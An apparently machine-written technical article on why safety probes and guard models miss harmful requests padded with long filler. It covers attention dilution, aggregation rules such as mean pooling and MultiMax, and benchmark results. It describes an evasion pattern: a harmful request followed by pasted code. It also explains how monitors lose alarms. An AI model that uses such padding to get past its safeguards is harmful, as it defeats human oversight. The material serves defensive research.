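# Why an early safety alarm in a long prompt may not stop a harmful answer

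## How safety detectors read a prompt and act on it

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies that offer one to the public add safety detectors, which are software that judges whether a request or the model's answer would help someone do serious harm. Developers train and test most of these detectors on short messages, but users can now send inputs as long as several books. A detector that does well on a paragraph may do badly on inputs that long.

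Suppose a user asks for help breaking into a company's payroll server, then pastes a huge amount of ordinary open-source code. When the detector processes the request, its score jumps well past the alarm threshold. It then processes the harmless code. At the end, the system treats the whole input as safe, and the model explains how to break in. If the user had sent only the request, the system would have refused.

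In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested detectors they were developing for Google's language model by placing harmful cybersecurity requests before a long stretch of code, after it, or just ahead of the last code repository. One detector trained only on short inputs missed 9.98% of short attacks and 87.88% of long ones. The figure for long attacks pools all the placements, so it does not show how often an alarm went off early but had no effect. The study also covers only the screening of inputs, not the answers the model would have given.

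### From text to a score

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of layers, each of which updates every token's list with information from other tokens. A token's list after a given layer is called its activations at that layer.

Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, the model computes how relevant every visible token is, converts those relevance values into weights that add up to one, and mixes in the tokens' content in proportion to their weights. Most current chat models restrict which tokens are visible. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the token at position t can draw only on positions 1 to t, because a mask sets the relevance of every later token to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. This restriction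 matches how these models write, since they produce one token at a time and later tokens don't exist yet.

A detector takes activations, or the text itself, and produces a score for how harmful the material looks. If the score exceeds a threshold, the detector raises an alarm. Unsafe recall is the share of harmful cases that the detector labels unsafe, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it labels unsafe. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Because almost all traffic is harmless, operators usually care a great deal about false positives, so they can rarely lower the threshold to catch more attacks. When Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds, for example, they gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack.

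### Where detection happens

The protected model is also a kind of detector, because developers train it to refuse harmful requests. If it refuses, it does so when it starts to write, after reading the whole input. Kramár and colleagues consider current training of this kind too fragile to rely on, which is the usual reason for adding another safeguard.

One addition is an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activations. Its main advantage is that it needs little extra computation, since the model has to compute those activations anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Anthropic, estimates that a probe across all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate 4-billion-parameter model takes about 8 billion operations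 per token.

A guard model is a separate model that labels inputs or outputs safe or unsafe. It reads the text from scratch and usually gives its label at the end. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of guard models in two versions. The generative version reads finished text and writes out a label. The streaming version scores the answer token by token, but its developers trained it to judge the user's prompt only at the prompt's final token. It wasn't trained to give a meaningful score any earlier, so it produces no early alarm that could be lost by the end of a long prompt.

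Other classifiers check the output as the model writes it. HaloGuard 2.0 (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), an openly released example, reads the user's prompt as context but scores only the tokens of the response. This can catch harm that the request did not reveal. It can also cause errors that a check on finished text avoids. The classifier can cut off an answer that would have stayed harmless, or flag harm after the user has already seen the dangerous part. *SentGuard* (2026) reports that judging isolated tokens gives unstable decisions and frequent false positives, and its design checks whole sentences and releases only text that has passed.

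An output classifier can learn to judge mainly the prompt, in which case it repeats the prompt check instead of adding an independent one. Lenin and colleagues tested the first version of their classifier on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, and it handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. In nearly all of its unsafe training examples, the harm began at the first token, so it had learned to judge the prompt and largely ignore the answer. They added a second round of training to correct this.

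### Four steps from score to action

Whatever the detector, the path from text to consequence has the same steps:

1. Token score: the detector assigns a number to the text at each token.
2. Aggregation: a formula, the aggregation rule, turns the many token scores into one score for the whole input.
3. Final verdict: a threshold or a further detector turns that score into the safe or unsafe label on which the system acts.
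4. Action: the application refuses, stops the answer, sends the case to a human reviewer, or carries on.

HaloGuard separates the score, the verdict and the action. It gives each response token a probability of being unsafe, and it judges the response unsafe if one token reaches 0.975 or two in a row reach 0.70. The verdict then latches, so later text cannot reverse it, and the application decides how to respond. *FreoStream* (2026) also separates verdict from action in its formal definition of a streaming guard, which gives every token a judgement (safe or unsafe) and an action (continue or block).

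In a guard model that gives its label at the last token, there is no visible boundary between the first two steps. Attention combines evidence from across the input inside the network, and there are no token scores to inspect. The protected model's own refusal is even harder to inspect because all of the steps happen inside that model. Separating the steps is still useful in both cases, but an evaluator has to infer which step failed instead of reading it from a log.

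"The classifier was evaded" can therefore describe different events. One possibility is that the token scores were low. HaloGuard misses 30.1% of harmful responses on WildGuardTest, a standard benchmark without long filler text (harmless text around the harmful passage), so length did not cause those misses. Under HaloGuard's rule, each miss means that no token reached 0.975 and no two adjacent tokens both reached 0.70.

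The token scores may also have been high but diluted by the aggregation rule. If 100 tokens in a 100,000-token input score 0.95 and the rest score 0.01, the average is about 0.011, while the maximum is still 0.95. Lenin and colleagues point out that a rule requiring a long run of high scores can never fire on a very short harmful answer, and that overall benchmark results don't reveal this defect because such answers are rare in most test sets.

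The verdict can be wrong even when the aggregate score is high. Many systems use a cascade, in which a detector that uses little compute passes suspicious cases to one that uses more, and the second detector may clear a case that the first was right to flag. It clears most of the cases it receives. In the trial that Cunningham and colleagues ran on live traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal, or roughly one escalated exchange in 110. Labels also depend on configuration. Qwen3Guard has a middle category, "controversial", which an operator may count as unsafe or safe, so the same output can count as a catch or a miss.

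Finally, the detector's verdict may be correct, but the system may act on it too late or not at all. Qwen3Guard leaves the decision to interrupt a conversation to the surrounding software. If that software only records the alarm, or stops the stream after sending the harmful paragraph, the user has the answer, yet the classifier's statistics still count a success. The end-to-end harm rate, the share of test cases in which the user receives an answer graded harmful, can therefore differ considerably from what the detector's recall would suggest.

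### What later text cannot change

In the payroll case, the request comes before the code. For a model that reads left to right, we can use this order to answer a question that would otherwise need an experiment.

Before the first layer, the list of numbers for each token in the request depends only on which token it is and where it stands. At the first layer, the mask lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the result does not depend on anything that comes later. Each later layer works from the previous layer's output under the same mask, so at every layer the activations of the request depend only on the request and whatever preceded it. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) states the general result that when several texts share a beginning, causal attention (the left-to-right kind) gives that beginning the same internal representation at every layer,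 whatever follows. Ordinary deployments rely on this when they store the intermediate results for past tokens and reuse them for each new one. If later text altered those results, the output would be wrong.

This property holds even when some layers don't use attention. In HaloGuard, 18 of the 24 layers carry a fixed-size running state from token to token instead of looking back over the full text. That state depends only on the text read so far, so later tokens cannot change what these layers computed earlier.

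So a probe that scores the request token by token gives those tokens the same scores whether the input ends there or continues through a whole codebase. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the request's highest score is 0.97, with or without the code after it. If the system calls the full input safe, the probe raised an alarm and a later step lost it. If the request's highest score is instead 0.6, the probe never raised an alarm on the request, and the code after it isn't the cause. The team needs a better detector in the second case, but in the first it may already have a good one and be discarding its output.

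Adding the code after the request doesn't change the activations at the request's positions, but it can change how later positions use them. A guard model that decides at its last token has to collect evidence from the request through attention, where the request competes with everything in between. The same is true of the protected model when it begins its reply, so the outputs of both models can change completely.

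*Causal2Vec* (2025), a paper on using such models to represent whole texts, says that early tokens are handicapped because they have no access to later ones. In a safety probe, this handicap causes false alarms. If the second page makes clear that a frightening first sentence belongs to a legitimate security exercise, the probe's score on that sentence does not change. A later step has to take the second page into account, but a step that can cancel a false alarm can also cancel a correct one.

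One of the two exceptions to the argument is when filler text comes before the harmful passage. The passage's tokens can then attend to all of the filler, which changes their activations, and their scores may never reach the threshold. Kramár and colleagues built some of their long test inputs in this order, so a miss on one of those inputs could mean that the alarm never fired.

The other kind of detector reads in both directions. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a guard in which every position attends to every other, so text at the end can alter the representation of the first word. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) found that a small two-directional classifier matched a guard model that writes out its reasoning first, even though the classifier had room for only a few hundred tokens of input. In a detector of this kind, filler added after a passage can suppress the early scores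 themselves if the detector reads the passage and the filler in one pass.

Some systems stretch the encoding of token positions as the input outgrows the length used in training. *YaRN* (2023) notes that with this method, every token's encoding changes whenever the stretching factor changes. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) mentions that implementers may hold the factor constant within a session. Anyone comparing a short input with a long one should check that both used the same factor, because otherwise the early activations may differ.

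There are three competing explanations for why a harmful passage early in a prompt can still lead to a harmful answer. The first is that the surrounding text dilutes the evidence by reducing the evidence share, which is the length of the harmful passage divided by the length of the whole input. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) gives this as the main reason why the average unsafe recall of 15 guard models fell from 76% to 25% as inputs grew from about 250 words to about 32,000. The second is that the detector raises the alarm at the right tokens, but its aggregation rule then discards it. The third is that the protected model detects the harm internally but answers anyway, because this internal detection does not control its output.

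## The view that surrounding text dilutes the evidence of harm

A guard model that gives its label at the last token divides a fixed total of attention among everything it has read, so every extra page of harmless code takes some away from the request to break into the payroll server. On this view, the guard misses the request because too little information about it reaches the last token. The same argument applies to the protected model as it starts its reply, but not to a probe that scores the request token by token.

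### The arithmetic of attention dilution

Attention dilution is the drop in attention to a fixed passage as the rest of the input grows. How fast attention drops depends on the softmax function, which turns relevance scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

Suppose an input has n tokens and m of them belong to the harmful passage. To keep the algebra short, give every filler token the same score s and every harmful token the score s + d, so that d is the passage's advantage. The passage then adds m·exp(s + d) to the sum and the filler adds (n − m)·exp(s). The factor exp(s) cancels, which leaves the passage with this share of the attention:

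m·exp(d) / (m·exp(d) + n − m)

If a harmful passage of 100 tokens has an advantage of 3, each of its tokens gets about 20 times the weight of a filler token, since exp(3) is about 20. In an input of 1,000 tokens, the passage receives about 0.69 of the attention. The filler outweighs it once the input exceeds about 2,100 tokens. The passage's share falls to 0.059 at 32,000 tokens and 0.002 at a million.

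Keeping the share at 0.69 would take an advantage of about 6.6 at 32,000 tokens and 10 at a million. Each tenfold increase in filler adds 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten, to the required advantage. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, gives the general condition that the right item's margin over the others, divided by the temperature, must exceed about log n. The temperature divides all the scores before the softmax, and lower values concentrate the weight on the highest-scoring items.

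The same result holds when scores vary from token to token, as real ones do. In *LaPA²*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied language models that follow an instruction placed at the start of the text, such as to write positively. Their version replaces exp(d) with the ratio of the instruction's average exponentiated score to that of everything else. As long as this ratio stays below some constant, the instruction's share of attention falls in proportion to one over the length of the text. The attention they measured closely matched such a curve, and the models followed the instruction less as they wrote. With one steering method, the first halves of 512-token outputs scored 92.5% for the requested sentiment and the second halves scored 74.9%.

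### The dispersion theorem

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that dilution is eventually unavoidable in a model built only from softmax attention and layers that process each token separately.

At temperature θ, a token's weight is exp(score/θ) divided by the sum of these exponentials over all n tokens. If the scores differ by at most δ, no weight can exceed exp(δ/θ)/n, because the sum is at least n times its smallest term. By the same reasoning, no weight can fall below exp(−δ/θ)/n. If δ and θ are fixed, every weight therefore shrinks on the order of 1/n as n grows.

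The rest of the proof shows that δ has a bound that doesn't depend on length. A language model has a finite vocabulary, so the lists of numbers that enter the first layer come from a finite set. Layers that process tokens separately are continuous functions, so they keep bounded values bounded. Attention layers output weighted averages, which can't lie outside the range of the values they average. The activations therefore stay within fixed limits at any length, and so do the scores the model computes from them.

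This is a problem for what Veličković and colleagues call sharp functions, whose output depends on a fixed number of inputs, however many the function receives. Taking the maximum of a list is sharp, while averaging it isn't. A guard that must label an input unsafe whenever any short passage in it is harmful is also computing a sharp function, but softmax attention drifts towards an average as the input grows. The researchers trained a small network with one attention head (a single attention computation; large models run many in parallel) to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. The head focused on the right item at those sizes, but its attention spread more evenly across the items as the sets grew beyond that.

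An experiment by Mohsenvand is the strongest evidence that dilution can make a network miss an answer it has learned to identify. He trained a network on a similar task, again with at most 16 items, and its accuracy fell to 42% on sets of 4,096. He then read the scores from the same trained weights at zero temperature, which keeps only the highest-scoring items instead of a weighted mixture. Accuracy was at least 99.96% at every size. The network had learned the right comparisons, but the weighted mixture had blurred them. If guard models fail in the same way, they may be able to do better on long inputs without learning anything new about harm.

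But the theorem describes a limit, and real inputs may be too short to come near it. Veličković and colleagues fed about 4,000 tokens of code to two of Google's open Gemma models and measured the spread δ in every head. In the smaller model, it averaged 5.7 and reached 14.8. If the 100-token passage has the highest possible score and all the filler has the lowest, a head with the average spread could give the passage at most 48% of its attention at 32,000 tokens and 3% at a million. The head with the widest spread could still give it more than 99% at a million. Dilution at the lengths people use today therefore has to be measured in each model. The theorem also doesn't cover hybrids such as HaloGuard, most of whose layers don't use attention.

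### When dispersion does not change the output

A layer's output is a weighted mixture of what the tokens contain. The theorem limits the weight of each token, but not the total weight of a group of tokens that grows with the input. If a thousand tokens all carry the same information, attention can spread evenly over them and the layer will still output that information.

This could matter a great deal for a harmful request at the start of a prompt. Soon after the request, when it still receives most of the attention, a token's activations can record that something harmful came before. Later tokens can copy that record. Then m would count every position that carries the record, and it could grow along with n. The theorem doesn't rule out guard models learning to do this, but whether they do has to be tested.

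*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) gives small examples of correct answers from attention that is spread out or on the wrong token. The models had to remember the last bit written in a sequence and ignore everything after it. The obvious solution is to put all the attention on the latest write instruction, but the paper notes that spreading it over every write instruction of the correct type works equally well. Some models gave a wrong token more attention than the right one and still answered correctly, because the right token's contribution to the output (its attention weight times its content) was still the largest. Training the models to focus more sharply cut errors by a factor of ten without eliminating them, and some models learned to focus sharply on the wrong place.

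So a fall in attention weight is weak evidence until someone checks how the output changes. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, using a small model trained to name the one relevant document among many in its input. With 500 documents, the relevant one supplied 0.91 of a key layer's attention output. With 10,000 documents, it supplied 0.01, and almost all of the output came from irrelevant documents, although the output as a whole shrank by only about 36%. The model's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 0.2%.

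Even here, dilution was only part of the problem. If the softmax had just spread the weight too thinly, individual heads would still have given the relevant document the highest score. At least one head in that layer did so for 98% of queries with 500 documents, but for only 8% with 10,000, so the scores themselves had become less reliable. The task was also harder than most long prompts, because many of the added documents came from a pool chosen for similarity to the queries. Ordinary code contains little that resembles a request to break into a server, so it should compete less strongly for attention.

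### Length-aware attention

If a passage needs an advantage that grows with the logarithm of the length, one fix is to scale the scores by that logarithm. Gollapudi and colleagues tested this by multiplying every score by s·log N, where N is the number of documents and s is a constant. If the relevant document scores Δ above a typical competitor, its share of attention becomes roughly 1/(1 + N^(1 − sΔ)), which no longer vanishes as N grows once sΔ exceeds 1. Accuracy with 10,000 documents rose from 0.2% to roughly 17%, close to the 20.2% of a conventional retrieval system built from the same base model. The relevant document still received only 0.019 of the layer's attention, up from 0.0018, so a small share can restore much of the performance.

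Another approach is to replace softmax, which never gives a token exactly zero weight, so every added token takes some weight from all the others. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) use entmax instead, which gives zero weight to any token below a threshold. Filler below that threshold doesn't change the other tokens' weights. With scaling that adjusts to input length, their model scored 95.3% on a synthetic recall task at 65,000 tokens after training on inputs of 64 tokens. A fixed threshold can cut off tokens that matter, so the model has to learn the scaling separately for each attention head.

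Yang and colleagues raise only the attention scores of the opening instruction, by α·log(l/p), where l is the total length and p is the instruction's length. If all scores start out equal, as they assume for simplicity, α = 1 brings the instruction's share of attention close to one half in long texts. This method depends on knowing where the instruction is, but a guard model is not given the location of the harm or told whether there is any.

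Sharpening every score avoids that problem, but it amplifies the model's existing ranking, so a filler token that outscores the harmful passage gets even more of the attention. Mohsenvand treats such misranking as a separate failure from dispersion. In his softmax networks, score errors of a few thousandths of the range made no difference among 16 items but decided the outcome among thousands. Reading at zero temperature doesn't fix a wrong ranking, and Veličković and colleagues warn that imposing it on a trained model can lower accuracy for this reason.

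### LongGuard's test of guard models

None of those experiments involved a safety detector. The most direct evidence on guard models comes from LongGuard, published in August 2026. Chen and colleagues took short harmful and harmless passages from 17 safety benchmarks and surrounded them with text from English Wikipedia. They first discarded any Wikipedia extract that at least one of a set of guard models flagged. They used eight total lengths, from 256 to 32,768 words, and placed the passages at five positions in the text. This produced 30,400 test inputs, 17,600 of them harmful, with some presented as user prompts and others as model answers.

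The study's 15 rows of results cover 13 guard models, because two versions of Qwen3Guard appear twice, once with the "controversial" category counted as unsafe (strict) and once as safe (loose). The fall from 76% to 25% is the average for the 13 models with both Qwen3Guards set to strict. Averaging all 15 rows gives 73% and 23%, so the loss is about 50 percentage points either way. The table gives unsafe recall, in percent, for some of the models and the average of the 13.

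| Guard model | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 78.6 | 68.9 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 74.4 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.9 | 84.6 | 80.0 | 62.8 | 33.5 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.1 | 37.7 | 25.9 | 15.7 | 14.5 |
| LlamaGuard4-12B | 55.5 | 25.1 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 64.4 | 47.3 | 17.1 | 21.7 | 25.1 |
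| WildGuard-7B | 86.4 | 76.3 | 13.7 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| Average of 13 models | 76.0 | 63.7 | 44.9 | 32.6 | 25.1 |

Losses varied widely between models, with WildGuard losing 86 points and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard losing 15. The softmax argument alone does not explain this gap, so much of it must come from how developers built and trained each guard.

Safe recall, the share of harmless inputs that the guards labelled safe, rose in 11 of the 15 rows and by 1.3 points on average. (Chen and colleagues' text calls the average change a fall, but their table shows a rise.) The guards mostly shifted towards "safe", as dilution predicts, whereas a general loss of accuracy with length would have produced more errors on harmless inputs too. At the greatest length, however, 39.7% of WildGuard's outputs and 36.0% of NemotronGuardV3's did not contain a readable label, and Chen and colleagues scored all of these as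 errors. Some of these models' apparent failures to detect harm are therefore failures to answer in the required format.

A different threshold may also catch some of the missed cases. In the strict streaming version of Qwen3Guard, unsafe recall fell from 84.6% to 18.4%, but the false-positive rate also fell, from 21.5% to 4.8%, so harmful and harmless inputs both moved towards "safe". If the harmful ones still scored higher than the harmless ones, a lower threshold for long inputs would catch more of them, though we can't work out how many from recall at a fixed threshold.

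The loss also occurs with filler other than encyclopedia text. Chen and colleagues took 800 of the passages and replaced the Wikipedia filler with real chat conversations, source code or Chinese text, then tested six of the guards. Between the shortest and longest inputs, unsafe recall fell by 41.3 points with conversations, 34.7 with code and 33.0 with Chinese text.

### Separating the evidence share from length

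In these inputs, the evidence share falls whenever the length rises, so either could cause the drop in unsafe recall. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues built a second set of inputs by repeating a harmful passage until it filled the whole length, which kept the evidence share at 100%. Unsafe recall fell from 85.4% to 67.5%, a loss of 17.9 points, compared with 50.9 points with filler. They conclude that dilution is the main cause and that length itself adds a smaller loss.

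The comparison shows that whether a long input defeats a guard depends on its content. But it can't fully isolate the effect of dilution, whatever inputs are used, because keeping the harmful share of the text constant as the length grows means adding harmful text. Repeating a 100-word passage to fill 32,768 words gives the guard more than 300 chances to detect it and puts a copy right next to the position where the guard produces its label. The 33-point gap between the two conditions therefore includes the benefits of repetition and of closeness to the end. Those benefits could also hide some of the damage from length, so the true effect of length may be larger than 17.9 points.

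Guards became worse at recognising inputs that contained only harmful text, so dilution by harmless text can't explain this remaining loss. Chen and colleagues suggest context-window limits and trouble with unfamiliar positions as possible causes.

### Measurements inside six guards

Chen and colleagues then studied six guards that use full attention. They measured how much attention the final position, where the guard produces its label, gave to the harmful passage, averaged over all heads and layers. As the input grew from 256 to 32,768 words, that attention fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, depending on the model, while the filler's share grew. When the harmful passage filled the whole input, the attention on it rose slightly instead.

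A fivefold drop is small for inputs that became 128 times longer. If harmful and harmless tokens had equal scores, the passage's share of attention would have fallen 128-fold. Some heads evidently keep attending to the passage much more than others. In each guard, the 5% of heads that attended to it most supplied between 28% and 52% of the attention it received. The general-purpose models that developers turned into these guards already have largely the same heads, and the safety training strengthened them.

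The next measurement was the margin, the guard's score for "unsafe" minus its score for "safe". A positive margin produces an unsafe label. On harmful inputs, the average margin shrank with length in all six guards, and in several of them the margin fell below zero in a large share of cases. With the repeated passage, the margin did not shrink consistently.

Attention, margin and recall were also correlated. Across the 48 combinations of six guards and eight lengths, after controlling for length, the correlation was 0.65 between attention and margin, 0.83 between margin and recall, and 0.56 between attention and recall. Chen and colleagues describe this as consistent with a causal chain, but not as proof of one. The high correlation between margin and recall is almost guaranteed, because the sign of the margin determines the label. The analysis did not control for the model, and guards that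 attend more to harmful passages at every length may simply be better guards, so the other two correlations partly reflect differences between guards.

### What happens when the filler or the attention changes

Interventions can give stronger evidence than correlations. In their first intervention, Chen and colleagues used harmful inputs of about 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 words, of which the six guards together caught 47.8%. When they hid everything except the harmful passage and the fixed template around the input, this share, called unsafe recall, rose to 70.2%, a reported gain of 22.5 points. When they hid the passage and showed an equal amount of filler instead, recall fell to 24.0%.

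Filler makes the guards miss many harmful passages, and shortening the input helps only if it keeps the harmful passage. Out of every 100 harmful inputs at these lengths, the guards missed about 52. When all the filler was removed, they caught 22 of those but still missed about 30. Filler doesn't explain these remaining misses, and the most likely reason is that the guards don't recognise those passages as harmful at all.

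The 24.0% is also odd, because the guards flagged inputs as unsafe when only harmless text was visible. These may have been false alarms, which would fit with the guards' average false-positive rate of 16.9% on the benchmark. Or, if the masking didn't block earlier computation, filler tokens after the passage may have carried information about it, much like the relay described above. If they were false alarms, some of the 47.8% caught at full length were correct only by chance.

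The second intervention tests attention directly. Chen and colleagues selected the 5% of heads that most consistently attended more to the passage than to the filler, then increased the attention from the final position to the passage in those heads. Doubling it raised unsafe recall by 1.5 points, quadrupling it raised recall by 3.8, and an eightfold increase raised it by 6.4. The same treatment of randomly chosen heads gave no useful gain in recall, so the selected heads contribute to the verdict.

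Still, 6.4 points is less than a third of the gain from hiding the filler, even though the largest multiplier exceeds the measured 3.0- to 5.1-fold fall. The intervention may have been too narrow: it changed one head in twenty and only at the final position, so it couldn't restore any evidence already weakened at positions in between. Hiding the filler may also help in ways that have little to do with attention weights, such as removing unrelated subject matter. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, so 6.4 points is best read as the part of the loss that direct causal evidence links to attention dilution in guards. Chen and colleagues also built two remedies based on the dilution account, checking the input in pieces and sharpening selected heads, but these could work even if the account is incomplete.

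### Results that dilution does not predict

In the formula, adding filler always lowers the passage's share. Chen and colleagues describe the fall in unsafe recall as monotonic, but it reverses in some of their results for individual models. NemotronGuardV2 caught 17.1% of harmful inputs at 4,096 words, 21.7% at 16,384 and 25.1% at 32,768. It also labelled more harmless inputs correctly at the two longer lengths than at 4,096 words, so it wasn't just flagging more of everything. NemotronGuardV3 and LlamaGuard4 recovered slightly between 16,384 and 32,768 words. These rises are small compared with the earlier losses, but something other than the evidence share must be affecting the verdict. Position matters too, since guards caught passages more often at either end of the input than in the middle.

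The effect of filler depends on its content as well as its quantity. At every length, unsafe recall was 1.7 to 4.5 points higher with filler on the same topic as the harmful passage than with random filler. This was unexpected, because related filler should score closer to the harmful passage and draw more attention away from it. Chen and colleagues suggest that related text keeps the guard primed for the risk.

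The result that is hardest to explain by dilution comes from prompts in which many harmful examples precede a harmful request. Longer prompts of this kind contain more harmful text, so the share of harmful evidence should not fall with length. Yet the six guards' average unsafe recall dropped from 93.3% at around 4,000 words to 39.4% in the longest group. Unreadable labels from one guard account for part of the drop, but one guard in six can lower the average by at most 17 points.

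The main benchmark has the opposite limitation because its filler is unrelated to the harmful passage. Someone who pastes a codebase after a request usually wants the model to use it, so a guard might treat the two as connected. Chen and colleagues also used code and conversations as filler, but these were unrelated to the passage too, and they name naturally occurring long inputs as the next thing to study. The 50-point loss was measured on short harmful passages placed in unrelated text, and the size of the loss in real traffic is still unknown.

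## The view that the scoring rule discards the early alarm

Code that comes after the payroll request in the prompt can't change a probe's scores on the request, so an alarm there can only be lost after scoring. On the second view, the aggregation rule loses it, and no signal has to fade inside the protected model. Engineers chose a formula that discards the alarm, and they can choose another without retraining the model.

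### What each rule does to a short passage

Suppose a prompt starts with a 50-token harmful request, followed by filler. A probe scores each token in the request +10 and each filler token −1, and the system raises an alarm if the combined score is above zero. Below, v_j is the score of token j and n is the number of tokens in the input.

**Mean pooling** adds up the scores and divides by the number of tokens:

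(v_1 + v_2 + … + v_n) / n

In the example this equals 550/n − 1, which is +0.1 at 500 tokens, zero at 550 and about −0.99 at 100,000. A page of code is therefore enough to cancel the alarm.

**A moving average** gives recent tokens more weight. It starts at E_0 = 0 and updates at each token:

E_j = α·v_j + (1 − α)·E_(j−1)

With α = 0.5, the average is practically +10 when the request ends. Over the next four tokens it drops to 4.5, 1.75, 0.375 and −0.31. With α = 0.1, the average takes 23 tokens to fall below zero, which is still too few when thousands follow. But Kramár and colleagues, who tested this rule with α = 0.5, use the highest value the average ever reached instead of the last one, so the score stays at +10 whatever follows.

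**Attention pooling** computes a second number for each token, its relevance a_j, and weights the scores by it:

Σ exp(a_j)·v_j / Σ exp(a_j)

The softmax from the previous section appears here too, but in a small formula on top of the model. If the request's tokens have a relevance advantage of d over the filler, the combined score falls to zero at 500·exp(d) filler tokens. An advantage of 3 keeps the score above zero for about 10,000 tokens. To keep it above zero for 900,000 tokens, the probe would need an advantage of about 7.5.

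Kramár and colleagues show that a probe can update this average as it reads, by moving the old value part of the way towards each new token's score. The fraction it moves is the new token's share of all the weight so far. In the example, the average is +10 when the request ends, so checking it then would have revealed the alarm, but each filler token after that lowers it.

**MultiMax**, a design from the same study, drops the weights. Each of the probe's heads (parallel scorers that can learn to respond to different things) contributes its highest score on any token, and the probe adds these up:

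Σ_h max_j v_(h,j)

With one head, the example gives +10 at every length.

**The maximum of rolling means** averages the scores in every window of w consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, introduced it for probes. The Gemini version uses windows of 10 tokens and weights the tokens inside each window by relevance:

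max_t [ Σ exp(a_j)·v_j / Σ exp(a_j) ], with j running from t − w + 1 to t

Any window inside the request scores +10, as a plain maximum would. The two methods differ when the probe misfires on one harmless token. If that token scores +10 and its neighbours score −1, the plain maximum is +10, but an equally weighted 10-token window containing it averages only +0.1.

Taking the maximum token score preserves false alarms as well as real ones. If each harmless token has a probability p of crossing the threshold, and the tokens are independent, the chance that at least one of n tokens crosses it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at one in a million, a harmless prompt of 500 tokens sets off the alarm 0.05% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens does so 59% of the time. Real token scores aren't independent, so these figures won't hold exactly, but a threshold that causes very few false alarms on short prompts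 can still cause far too many on long ones.

### The Gemini probes on long inputs

The main test of these rules is a January 2026 study by Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Their probes take as input the activations of one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team trained most of the probes on 3,175 examples, none of them long, and also set the thresholds on short prompts. For each design, they trained 100 versions from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on the short validation data.

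The team then tested the probes on very long prompts. The harmless ones combined an ordinary coding question with whole code repositories and averaged over 900,000 tokens. The team built the long attacks in a similar way.

The table gives error rates in percent. The last two columns come from a second set of results with stricter thresholds, for which the team weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic 50 times as heavily as a missed attack, instead of 10 times.

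| Probe and aggregation rule | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed (stricter) | Long harmless prompts flagged (stricter) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69 | 99.13 | 0.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.37 | 1.73 | 13.55 | 4.76 | 4.19 |
| Attention pooling | 9.98 | 87.88 | 0.0 | 92.21 | 0.0 |
| Trained with attention pooling, tested with MultiMax | 8.35 | 0.0 | 43.97 | 2.16 | 3.82 |
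| MultiMax | 15.31 | 0.4 | 7.76 | 3.90 | 3.33 |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.51 | 0.0 | 82.14 | 0.87 | 23.40 |
| Maximum of rolling means (selected probe) | 8.58 | 3.03 | 1.23 | 9.96 | 0.37 |
| Trained with rolling means, tested with MultiMax | 8.12 | 1.73 | 1.85 | 4.76 | 0.49 |
| Attention pooling, trained on long inputs | 9.40 | 1.34 | 1.17 | – | – |

The probes trained on short inputs all detect short attacks about equally well. On long attacks, those that take a maximum catch almost all of them, while the two that average over the whole input miss nearly all.

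The first two rows are the best evidence for the scoring-rule view, because the moving-average probe is trained in the same way as the mean probe but uses a different formula at test time. Misses fall from 99.13% with the mean probe to 1.73% with the moving-average probe. The third and fourth rows show the same comparison for attention pooling, where misses fall from 87.88% to zero. The best of the 100 versions may differ from row to row, so the weights need not be identical, but a different random start is unlikely to explain gaps this large. The token scores were evidently good enough to catch the long attacks, and averaging them over the whole prompt caused the misses.

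The 20-head MultiMax probe's miss rate of zero is unimpressive by itself, because the probe also flagged 82.14% of harmless long prompts and so would presumably have flagged most of the attacks for the code alone. The results at the stricter thresholds are more informative: the linear probe with the moving average caught over 95% of the attacks while flagging 4.19% of harmless long prompts, and the mean flagged nothing.

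Much of the false-alarm problem came from thresholds that suited short prompts. With a different threshold, the probe trained with attention pooling and tested with MultiMax had a false-positive rate of 3.82% on long inputs, down from 43.97%, and missed 2.16% of attacks. Attention pooling had the opposite problem. It flagged no harmless long prompts, so its threshold was probably too high for them. A lower one might have caught some of the missed attacks, but error rates at two thresholds aren't enough to tell how many.

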